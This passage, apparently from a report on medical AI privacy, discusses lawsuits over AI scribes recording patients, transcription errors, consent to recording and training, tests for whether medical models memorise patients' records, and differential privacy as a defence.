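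If the allegation about inserted statements is true, a developer building a training set only from recordings of patients whose charts record consent would still include patients whom nobody had asked.

On 7 April 2026 three patients filed a proposed class action in federal court against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the providers did not obtain "meaningful, informed consent" before recording. It relies on California's wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws and on the Federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim looks harder to win than the state claims, because the doctors had agreed to the recording. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the suit does not name Abridge as a defendant, and that HIPAA compliance is not a complete defence against such claims. When the firm wrote, no court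 had tested the allegations.

*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026), published on 5 November 2026, reports a third suit, a newly filed class action claiming that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The report links the case to Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and the network's parent company, Highmark Health. Highmark also runs an insurance business, and according to Abridge (2025), their partnership includes a tool for prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of treatment) that works during the conversation. Patients in that network might reasonably want to know whether the insurance business receives anything from the recording.

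Training is central to the fourth suit, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent of two patients, whose care included mental health services, alleges that nobody mentioned the scribe. Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (29 November 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the hospital of letting Abridge use recordings to improve its products. Some families allegedly agreed to be recorded without learning about the training. The hospital says it "strongly" disputes the allegations. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but courts usually decide that long after a suit is filed, so it may still be only a proposed class action. Ohio is a one-party consent state, so the claim about undisclosed training matters more there than it would in California.

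### Who may hear the recording

In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington State asked for the recording of a March 2026 telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. In August the trial judge ruled that she had no right to it, because the clinic kept the audio for administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. The American Medical Association, which filed a brief supporting the clinic, calls it one of the first such rulings in the country.

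The comparison with handwritten notes is weaker if the vendor keeps the audio for its own use, because doctors do not send their notes to a company that might build products from them. The ruling also means a patient in her position can read the note but cannot check it against what she said.

Clinicians may know little more than patients do about what happens to recordings. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced its adoption of Abridge in 2024. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), mental health staff there said that they must get patients' consent, but that the process does not explain where the recordings go, how long they stay there or who has access. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, said that when she asked about privacy, managers assured her that Kaiser was compliant but declined to show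 proof. Ligia Pacheco, who provides therapy remotely, said a supervisor had called it unprofessional for a colleague to raise concerns about AI.

Marcucci-Morris also said that managers recommend Abridge to therapists who face discipline for late notes, which she considers coercive. She represents colleagues for their union and sits on its bargaining committee, so she is herself a party to disputes about workload. A senior executive of Kaiser's medical group said in a press release that the group had adopted the tool after "careful review and diligent testing" and that patients and doctors liked it. That does not answer the staff's question about storage, and a therapist who does not know where a recording goes cannot get informed consent to it.

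### Errors in transcripts and notes

Researchers measure transcription by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The acted British consultations averaged about 1,500 words, so the 7.7% error rate measured on French medical students in 2026 would mean about 115 errors per consultation. All words count equally in this rate, so losing "not" from "I'm not taking the warfarin" counts the same as losing an "um".

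Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Current systems make far fewer errors overall, but error rates by accent or ethnicity are hard to find for today's commercial scribes, so a hospital should ask for them before buying one.

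Speech recognition can also invent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI's Whisper made up phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the clips tested in 2023. This happened more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, than for others (1.7% against 1.2%), apparently because their speech contains longer pauses. Also in 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose scribe UC San Diego uses, had built its product on Whisper and erased the audio to keep data safe. Erasing the audio protects patients, but doctors then can't check a doubtful sentence against the recording.

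The language model that drafts the note makes its own mistakes. In the AI-written notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, the omission rate was 3.45%, higher than the rate of inventions. Omissions are also harder for doctors to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In a randomised trial of Microsoft's and Nabla's scribes among 238 doctors at UCLA, published in 2025, the doctors reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". The trial relied on their impressions, so it does not provide an error rate.

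The software may mishear some patients more often than others. If busy doctors miss the same share of errors for everyone, those patients' signed notes will contain more mistakes, and a model trained on the notes will learn from those mistakes. Keeping the audio until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read it would let both check the note against the recording.

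### Consent to recording and consent to training

A hospital needs to ask patients separately for consent to record a consultation and to use the recording to train AI, so that they can agree to one and refuse the other.

| | Recording | Training |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Before recording starts, at every visit | At another time, such as after the visit |
| Who must agree | Everyone in the conversation | The patient, and anyone else whose words the developer keeps |
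| What to explain | Which company receives the audio, how long it keeps it and who may listen | Whether the company gets audio or text, what it will build and whether it will sell it |
| Form | An oral answer that the clinician enters in the chart | A signed form, separate from other paperwork |
| After a no | The clinician writes the note, and care is unchanged | The scribe works as usual, and the vendor deletes the recording on schedule |
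| After a change of mind | Recording stops at once | The company leaves the data out of its next training run |

UC San Diego already asks for written consent once a year and oral consent from everyone in the room at each visit. The yearly form could include a separate item on using recordings to train AI. *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, guidance from British Columbia's privacy regulator (OIPC BC), requires organisations to re-examine each new use of a scribe, which may mean asking patients for consent again. The Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis advises clinics to consider whether they need to keep recordings and transcripts.

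Asking for consent after the visit matters because a patient waiting for treatment may find it hard to refuse her doctor. But fewer patients will answer, and if those with less common accents are the least likely to, the next speech model will be trained on too few of their recordings. The hospital should compare the patients who agree with those who attend, and follow up in patients' own languages.

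The hospital must also check that the conversations about consent take place. Software should never fill in the consent statement automatically. The doctor has to ask for consent before the recording begins, so the audio will not contain the question. The doctor should therefore ask the patient to repeat her consent once the app is running. Someone can then compare a random sample of recordings with the charts. If all 100 recordings in the sample include the patient's consent, up to 3% of the others may still lack it. The hospital can attach the patient's answer about use for training to the recording and set it to "no" until she signs, so that her recording is left out of the training set if the form is forgotten.

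## Testing whether a trained model reveals its patients

A hospital can follow every rule on consent and de-identification and still produce a model that reveals information about the people in its training data. Testing for such leaks is difficult because a good medical model should infer facts about patients, and a correct inference can look just like a memorized fact.

### Three kinds of disclosure

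A trained model might reveal that a particular patient's record was in its training set. How much this matters depends on who else was in the set. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who can show that a coworker's record was there learns that the coworker had cancer. Showing that the record was in a dataset of all emergency visits to a city hospital would reveal much less.

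A model might also reveal a diagnosis that the person asking did not know. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with only high blood pressure and knee pain. If it suggests tuberculosis in the second case because that same patient had the disease in the training data, it has revealed memorized information about the patient.

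A model reveals a patient most directly by reproducing part of a record, such as several lines of a discharge note. Even then, a match alone proves little, because notes are full of stock phrases that a model could write without having seen the hospital's files. Each kind of disclosure therefore needs its own comparison with what a model could produce without those files.

| Disclosure | What a sound model may also do | Useful comparison |
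|---|---|---|
| Membership | Make confident predictions about typical patients it has never seen | Models trained with and without the record |
| Hidden diagnosis | Infer a disease from symptoms, drugs and tests | Similar patients outside the training set |
| Reproduced record | Write stock phrases and usual sequences of tests | The same model before it trained on the records |

### Six tests on a model of hospital codes

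Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV to continue a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results. They assumed that an outsider could prompt the model but not inspect its parameters.

The trajectory test gives the model the start of a training patient's record and measures how closely the model's next 100 codes match the real ones. Across 3,000 patients, longer prompts produced closer matches. But the closest matches were for short records made up mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, which the model could have predicted for almost anyone.

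The sensitivity test covers codes that would do more harm if revealed, such as those for infections like HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse and mental illness. The researchers removed directly related codes from the prompt and had the model continue each record many times. They flagged a patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The table gives the AUROC for each type of diagnosis, with the number of flagged patients in brackets.

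| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 (0) | 0.622 (0) | 0.604 (0) |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 (6) | 0.706 (49) | 0.669 (8) |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 (8) | 0.719 (41) | 0.681 (11) |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 (23) | 0.751 (162) | 0.724 (202) |

Someone who knew only a patient's age would have learned nothing specific to that patient from the model. When prompted with 50 codes, the model did much better, and 72% of the patients it flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis. However, a model that had learned general medical knowledge without memorizing any patient's record would also improve with longer prompts. For example, one flagged record included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, from which the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might.

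Another flagged patient was a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because they see nothing in the prompt that points to alcohol. That is debatable, since heavy drinking is a common cause of falls. Running the same test on patients the model had never seen would have helped settle this, but the published results appear to cover only training patients.

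The researchers followed up with a perturbation test, which changes the patient's age and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If a prediction of hepatitis C disappears when the patient becomes a year older, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the published examples, predictions stayed much the same at neighbouring ages, and alcohol abuse became less likely only for considerably older patients, which suggests a general pattern. To check that the test could detect memorization, the researchers built a toy model with a planted rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must produce the rare digit 9. The 9 appeared in every continuation, but in only about 2.5% after they changed the first digit. Memorized patient data would probably show a less distinct change.

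The other three tests found little:

- The probing test trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it summarises a record. The AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57.
- The membership test compared the model's confidence on records from the training and test sets, using up to 1,024 codes per patient. The difference was not statistically significant.
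- The subgroup test found no flagged patients among those aged 85 or over. Among patients with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the data, two prompts led to sensitive predictions. But those prompts contained the codes for sedative dependence and a manic episode, so they had already given the secret away.

### Membership inference as a comparison of confidence

Models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. But confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a record was in the training set, because a model may assign 99% confidence to a textbook pneumonia case it never trained on and 60% to an unusual case it did train on. The best current attacks therefore estimate how confident the model would be about a particular record with and without having trained on it.

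To test whether a model was trained on a patient's record, an attacker can train reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and note the confidence p that each gives to the correct answer. The attacker converts each p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. This gives one curve for models trained on the record and another for the rest. The attacker then queries the real model once and checks which curve its logit fits better.

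The further apart the curves, the better the attack works. For a single record, the attack's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that models which trained on a woman's chest X-ray have an average logit of 3 (a confidence of about 95%), that other models have an average of 2 (about 88%), and that the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups:

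AUROC = Φ((3 − 2) / √(0.25 + 0.25)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

For a more typical patient, training on the record might raise the average logit only from 2.0 to 2.1, which gives a score of 0.56. If one patient in 100 has a score of 0.92 and the other 99 have 0.50, the average score is 0.504. A developer who looks only at that average will conclude that nobody is at risk.

### Near-perfect attacks on some patients

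Knolle and colleagues checked for such patients in seven datasets: chest X-rays from Stanford and from Boston, mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms, and emergency department records from MIMIC-IV-ED. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so each patient's records were used to train about 100 models and left out of the rest. They gave each patient the score of her highest-scoring record, because recognising one record is enough to reveal that she was in the training set.

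Averaged over all the records, the attack was little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some individuals the attack almost never failed. Careless training does not explain this, because Knolle and colleagues had taken explicit steps against overfitting. Chance does not explain it either. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.04, and taking the highest of several scores raises the result only a little, to far below 0.95.

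Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose as follows.

| Model | Patients scoring 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small image network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger image network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

The bottom two rows show the same transformer design, so more detailed images, as well as more parameters, seem to raise the risk. The transformer with the sharper images also diagnosed skin conditions much better than the networks, so developers face a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. There was no such trade-off on Stanford's chest X-rays, where the transformers exposed more patients and were less accurate.

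Some groups of patients were more vulnerable than others. Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records that were easiest to identify with the whole dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, records of Black patients were 31% more common in this group than in the dataset overall, those of cancer patients 18% more common, and those of patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, 126% more common. If 10% of all records came from Medicaid patients, for example, about 23% of the most exposed records would come from them.

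A likely reason is that the model has few similar patients to learn a general pattern from, so an unusual record changes it more. Among the mammograms, scans with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models had been trained only to judge breast density. Across the datasets, small groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed records, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the difference.

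The attacker needs at least part of the patient's record. For MIMIC-IV-ED, Knolle and colleagues gave the attacker only age, sex, main complaints, vital signs and the triage score. The attack became weaker overall, but some patients remained easy to identify. An employer or relative could plausibly know many of these details, though probably not the exact blood pressure.

An attacker also no longer needs to train 100 reference models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, using a single existing model from another hospital as the reference. The AUROC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston one. The members came from one hospital and the non-members from the other, so the attacks may have succeeded partly by distinguishing Stanford's X-rays from Boston's. A real attacker could also use that difference, but success gained this way is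 not evidence that the models memorised individual patients.

Knolle and colleagues also trained models on the electrocardiograms and mammograms with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a model. Lower values of a setting called ε give stronger protection, and the risk to the most vulnerable patients fell as ε did. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the theoretical limit. At the strictest setting, ε = 1, some patients' scores did, because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had several. The mammography set has 360,159 images of 19,429 women, or about 19 each. Full protection would require a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

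### Random markers in patients' records

Knolle and colleagues studied classifiers, while Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested a generative model in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. It was a small GPT-2-style model trained to continue the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. To distinguish memorisation from medical inference, the researchers trained a second copy on records that each ended with a random marker, A or B. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the marker, so a model can predict it better than chance only if it has memorised it.

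The model recovered markers with an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for patients it had not seen, so it had memorised the training data, but only weakly. It gave the correct marker a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients and the wrong marker a probability above 55% for 22,311, a difference equal to 3.6% of all patients. It gave a probability above 75% to the correct marker for one patient and to the wrong marker for one other.

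A weak result is informative only if the test could have found a strong one, so Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained another model on just 1,000 patients. That model recovered those patients' markers almost perfectly but did no better than chance for everyone else.

They also tested whether the original model would reveal a hidden diagnosis of depression. They chose 300 patients with that diagnosis from the training set and 300 whom the model had not seen. For each patient, they gave the model the shortest opening of the record that distinguished it from all others in the training set, then generated 20 continuations.

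| Patients | Continuations with depression, training patients | Continuations with depression, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model predicted depression somewhat more often for patients who had it, but it did so equally well for patients outside its training data, which suggests that it inferred the diagnosis rather than recalled it. In a third test, the model had to reconstruct 100 codes from the middle of a record, and it did at most 0.7 percentage points better for patients in its training data.

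The depression test could have missed some leaks. For about a third of the patients, the diagnosis first appears more than 1,000 codes into the record, and the model's continuations might not reach that far. An average over 300 people could also hide one or two whose records the model has memorized, just as near-random averages hid such cases in Knolle's datasets.

### Language models trained on notes

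The first careful test on clinical notes was reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) inserted invented names into the MIMIC-III notes, trained the language model BERT on them, and tried to recover patients' conditions from their names. For diagnosis codes, the standard version of the model scored an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.926 for ignoring the name and guessing the most common conditions. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the notes barely helped the attack.

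BERT was built to fill in missing words rather than write text, so this is weak evidence about today's text generators. Lehman and colleagues got mixed results when they attacked the model by making it generate text, and they warned that better attacks might succeed.

Recent results are more worrying. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned language models to diagnose patients, using the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale, which still contained identifiers. They then gave the models the opening of each record and checked whether the continuation included 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the original. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

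| Opening supplied | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

In the middle column, the model given a 500-token opening produced matches for 7% of the records before it had trained on any of them, probably because notes repeat stock phrases and their own earlier text. That is about a quarter of the figure after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning accounts for only the remaining three quarters.

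In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, which Li and colleagues checked against the original records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were places. They do not give a count for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the dates and ages may have matched by chance or been copied from the prompt. This is a less likely explanation for the names, although some of those belong to doctors rather than patients.

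The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of substance use or similar histories and 32 statements about who had given the patient's medical history. They argue from the missed identifiers that de-identification may not be enough. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, since 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex, which HIPAA does not list as an identifier. But the other sensitive details would mostly survive de-identification, because they are part of the medical story.

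Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaks avoids only the last part of the rise in memorisation. In a related model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnosis kept improving until the seventh. Given a 100-token opening, the model produced a match for 7.5% of records at the seventh pass and 11.6% at the tenth.

De-identified notes can also end up in a model's output. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model whose training data include MIMIC-III. Given the first 50 tokens of each sample, Me-LLaMA reproduced a 30-token passage for 15.3% of the samples, compared with 0.1% for the general model Llama 2. They did not try targeted attacks, which might extract more.

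### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging risk across patients. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a language model fine-tuned on questions and answers about MIMIC-IV patients, and got an AUROC of 0.539, where 0.5 is chance. The averages from Tonekaboni, Stibbe and Knolle are similarly low. Only Knolle and colleagues retrained models often enough to measure the risk to each patient, so the other studies cannot rule out a few very exposed people. Stibbe's marker scores also cover each patient, but they come from one training run and measure how well a model links an arbitrary letter to a history, whereas Knolle's measure how much the whole record changes a prediction about that record.

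The type of model determines which disclosures are possible. A classifier that returns only a risk of pneumonia cannot reproduce a note, so membership is the main concern. A generator can leak in all three ways, and an attacker can combine them. The attacker generates many passages, then uses a membership test to pick out those that are probably real. Lehman and colleagues report that an attack of this kind on the general language model GPT-2 was right for up to 67% of the passages it selected. Image generators have the same weakness. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found that smaller models and larger datasets reduced memorization, and that overtraining increased it.

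Size probably explains part of the gap between the two generators of patient data. Li's Llama model has about 160 times as many parameters as Stibbe's model and was trained on a twentieth as many patients. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in membership inference, with AUROCs ranging from about 0.5 for large models pretrained on varied text to about 0.9 for small fine-tuned ones. A model that a hospital fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own notes is closer to the high-risk end of that range.

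The attacks also differ in what the attacker must already have. To get Li's results, an attacker needs the beginning of the patient's record, and to get Tonekaboni's, dozens of codes in the right order. Few outsiders have either, though a former employee or someone with a stolen file might. Exact wording matters less for membership inference. When Nemecek and colleagues paraphrased the questions and answers, their attack worked as well as before, but still only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.540.

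Even a strong membership attack is of limited use to someone with no prior reason to suspect that a patient was in the dataset. For the woman whose X-ray gave an AUROC of 0.92, a test with its threshold halfway between the two curves correctly identifies 84% of members like her and wrongly identifies 16% of non-members as members. If the attacker already thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the dataset, a positive result will be right about 84% of the time. If only one in 100 such women was in it, a positive result will be right about 5% of the time. The danger is greatest when the attacker knows which hospital treated her and needs only to confirm that she was in its cancer dataset.

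### What to test and report

A developer should first write down who might attack the model and what they would know, then set a pass mark before seeing any results. *Osler* (2026) describes medical decision models that drew about a third of their training data from MIMIC-IV. Its membership test compared admissions from before 2014, which were in the training data, with later ones. Even the original language models, which had not yet trained on these data, scored about 0.54, because the older admissions differ slightly in wording and types of patient. After training, the scores had risen by 0.047 for the larger model and 0.025 for the smaller, both below the 0.05 limit the developers had set in advance.

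Subtracting the starting score was right, and it casts some doubt on studies that didn't. Llemr's score of 0.539 is no higher than what *Osler* found in untrained models, so some or all of it may reflect differences between the two sets of questions. But a limit on the average does not protect individual patients. If training raised the score of one patient in ten from 0.50 to 0.95 and changed nobody else's, the average would rise by only 0.045 and the model would pass.

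For a small classifier, the developer can measure each patient's risk by repeating Knolle's method. This is practical, since all the experiments in that study would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The data must be split into random halves by patient rather than by record. When Knolle and colleagues first split it by record, some of a patient's similar records remained in the training data of models meant to exclude her, so the test underestimated the risk.

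Most hospitals cannot retrain a large language model 200 times. They can instead put random markers in a separate training run, as Stibbe and colleagues did, and concentrate the other tests on patients with rare diseases, unusual histories or many similar notes. Removing exact duplicates does not fully protect patients with many similar notes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The developer should therefore search the model's output for close matches as well as identical ones.

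| Disclosure | Test | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compare models trained with and without each patient | Share of patients above 0.95, the highest scores, and the results for each group |
| Hidden diagnosis | Remove related codes, prompt the model, then change the patient's age | Rates for training patients and similar unseen patients, at each prompt length |
| Reproduced record | Supply the openings of real notes, before and after fine-tuning | Matching passages, with names counted separately from dates |

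Testers should also run every test on a model known to leak, such as one overtrained on 1,000 patients. If the test doesn't detect that leak, a clean result on the real model is not evidence that it protects its patients. They should also report how many patients they tested, because even if none of 3,000 random patients scores above 0.95, up to about 230 people in a training set the size of Stibbe's could still do so.

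The results apply only to the version of the model that the developer tested. During fine-tuning, a model memorises new text and may retain what it memorised earlier. Li and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on exam questions still reproduced most of the passages it had memorised from clinical guidelines. A hospital that adapts someone else's model should therefore test for leaks from the original training data as well as from its own data.

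## Limiting what a model and its users can learn about a patient

Suppose the company with the 100,000 discharge notes has fine-tuned a note-writing model on them and finds that the model reproduces some of the text. The company can retrain the model so that it learns less from each patient, replace the notes with artificial ones, or restrict who may use the model. If the notes came from several hospitals, it could also train the model without collecting them in one place. None of these measures prevents every kind of leak, and most make the model less accurate or take extra time.

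### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a model. Training must involve chance, so that the same data can lead to slightly different models. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, gives the standard definition. Let M be the training process, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results, such as all models that give a certain patient a high risk of HIV. The process is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

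P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P stands for probability and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

Take ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record was in the training data. Whatever model the outsider then sees, it was at most 2.718 times as likely to result with her record as without it. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's belief can rise to at most

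0.5 × 2.718 / (0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.73

The limit holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It weakens quickly as ε grows.

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Differential privacy does not stop a model from correctly inferring medical facts about a patient. If thousands of records show that a certain drug combination indicates HIV, the model will predict HIV for anyone who takes those drugs, whether or not their own record was in the training data. The guarantee also covers only the data used in the differentially private training, not text that a language model memorised before the hospital fine-tuned it.

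### Training with clipped gradients and noise

A neural network learns from a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to fit an example better. The usual private method, DP-SGD, changes how training uses these gradients:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for each example in a small batch.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual patient's gradient has length 5, the software divides that gradient by 5.
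3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It updates the model, and a program called a privacy accountant tracks how much of the permitted ε the training has used so far.

Suppose a batch contains 64 notes, each note's push on the model is limited to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If all 64 notes push the model the same way, their combined push can reach 64, and the noise hardly matters. One patient's note can push the model by at most 1, so the noise can hide details that appear only in that note, while the model still learns patterns that many notes share.

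### Protecting a patient who has many records

The standard differential privacy guarantee covers one training example, so it is weaker for a patient with several notes. With δ = 0, the ε for a patient is the ε for one note times the number of notes. At ε = 1 per note, an outsider who starts out 50% sure that a patient's notes were in the training data could become 88% sure if the patient has two notes, and 99.3% sure if the patient has five. The sickest patients tend to have the most notes, and so the weakest protection.

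The company could use only one note for each of its 44,000 patients, but it would lose the other 56,000 notes. It could instead combine all of a patient's gradients before clipping, so that someone with 20 notes has no more influence than someone with one. Bhujel points out that protecting whole patients usually requires more noise or fewer training steps for the same ε.

### PrivMedChat

Bhujel built PrivMedChat, a medical chatbot, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and consultations from MedDialog. Training had three stages, all of which used clipping and noise. Bhujel first trained the model to imitate the doctors' replies, then trained a separate model to score each doctor's reply higher than one that a language model had written in the role of a non-expert. Finally, Bhujel trained the chatbot to write replies that scored well.

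Bhujel ran six membership attacks on each version and tested it on 500 PubMedQA questions about biomedical research, each with a yes, no or maybe answer.

| Model | AUROC of the six attacks | PubMedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 0.500–0.518 | 55.4% |
| Imitation stage only, no noise | 0.515–0.548 | 64.2% |
| Imitation stage only, ε from 1 to 7 | 0.511–0.555 | 53.4–55.4% |
| PrivMedChat, ε from 1 to 7 | 0.510–0.555 | 53.6–55.2% |

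On PubMedQA, the noise cancelled the whole benefit of training. The original model answered "yes" to almost everything and got only 0.6% of the "no" questions right. Training without noise raised this to 52.6%, while PrivMedChat scored between 4.6% and 12.7%. Because the original model already tended to answer "yes", the noise more likely kept training from correcting this tendency than caused it, although Bhujel describes it as a side effect of noise.

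The chatbot did learn to write more like the doctors. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the doctors' words, fell from 37.3 to 24.5 at ε = 7, compared with 20.0 for the imitation stage without noise. But its answers could still be inaccurate. Asked about a man on a ventilator after a cardiac arrest, PrivMedChat wrote that he was "breathing on his own with the help of a machine".

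Three language models acting as judges gave PrivMedChat a higher overall score (2.86) than the model trained without noise (2.40). But the model without noise had completed only the imitation stage, and the judges did not score one that had completed all three stages without noise. The extra stages may therefore explain the difference.

The attacks provide no evidence that the noise improved privacy, because they also did little better than chance on the models without noise. They failed even on a version Bhujel overtrained to make it leak (0.505 to 0.531), which suggests that they could not have detected a leak in PrivMedChat. Bhujel also planted 25 artificial strings in the training data and could not extract any of them from any model.

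The mathematical guarantee may be weaker than claimed. Under Bhujel's rule, the ε values of the three stages add up to the total, but in the published accounts each stage has the full amount. The version labelled ε = 1 would then have a total of 3, and an outsider's belief could rise from 50% to 95%, rather than to 73%. The δ of one in 100,000 is also high for 174,957 training examples. The definition would allow a process that published each example with that probability, exposing 1.7 of them on average. DP-SGD does not behave this way, but developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records to rule out such a process.

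### How much accuracy noise costs, and for whom

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. These five results from the review show how much the drawbacks of differential privacy vary.

| Data | Measure | No noise | ε from 7.5 to 10 | ε of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
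| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% | 81.6% |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 61% | About 43% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models can remain clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, and that an ε of about 1 often causes a substantial loss. They describe values from 5 to 10 as strong protection. That seems inconsistent with the definition, which allows a 50% guess to become near certainty at ε = 10. Real attacks usually fall well short of the theoretical limit, so training at ε = 10 may still help. But a developer who relies on it needs evidence from attacks on the actual model, because the guarantee alone provides very little protection.

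Small groups are likely to lose the most accuracy. If only two of the 64 notes in a batch come from patients with a rare disease, their combined contribution to the update is at most 2, compared with noise of 1. Clipping makes this worse, because unusual patients tend to have longer gradients and the software shortens those most. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives both effects mathematically for a simple type of network. The patients whom membership attacks identify most easily also tend to come from small groups, so the noise may reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need its protection.

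Experiments on patient data suggest the same. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) found that DP-SGD lost important information about dying patients and ethnic minorities. The usual comparisons between groups did not always reveal this, because the private models performed poorly for everyone. More recently, *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* reported that noise destabilised predictions on MIMIC-IV most for patients who died in hospital, and made the model rely more on ethnicity and type of insurance. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these effects.

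Only five of the 74 studies in the review examined the effect on patient groups. A developer should therefore compare the private and ordinary versions of a model for each group.

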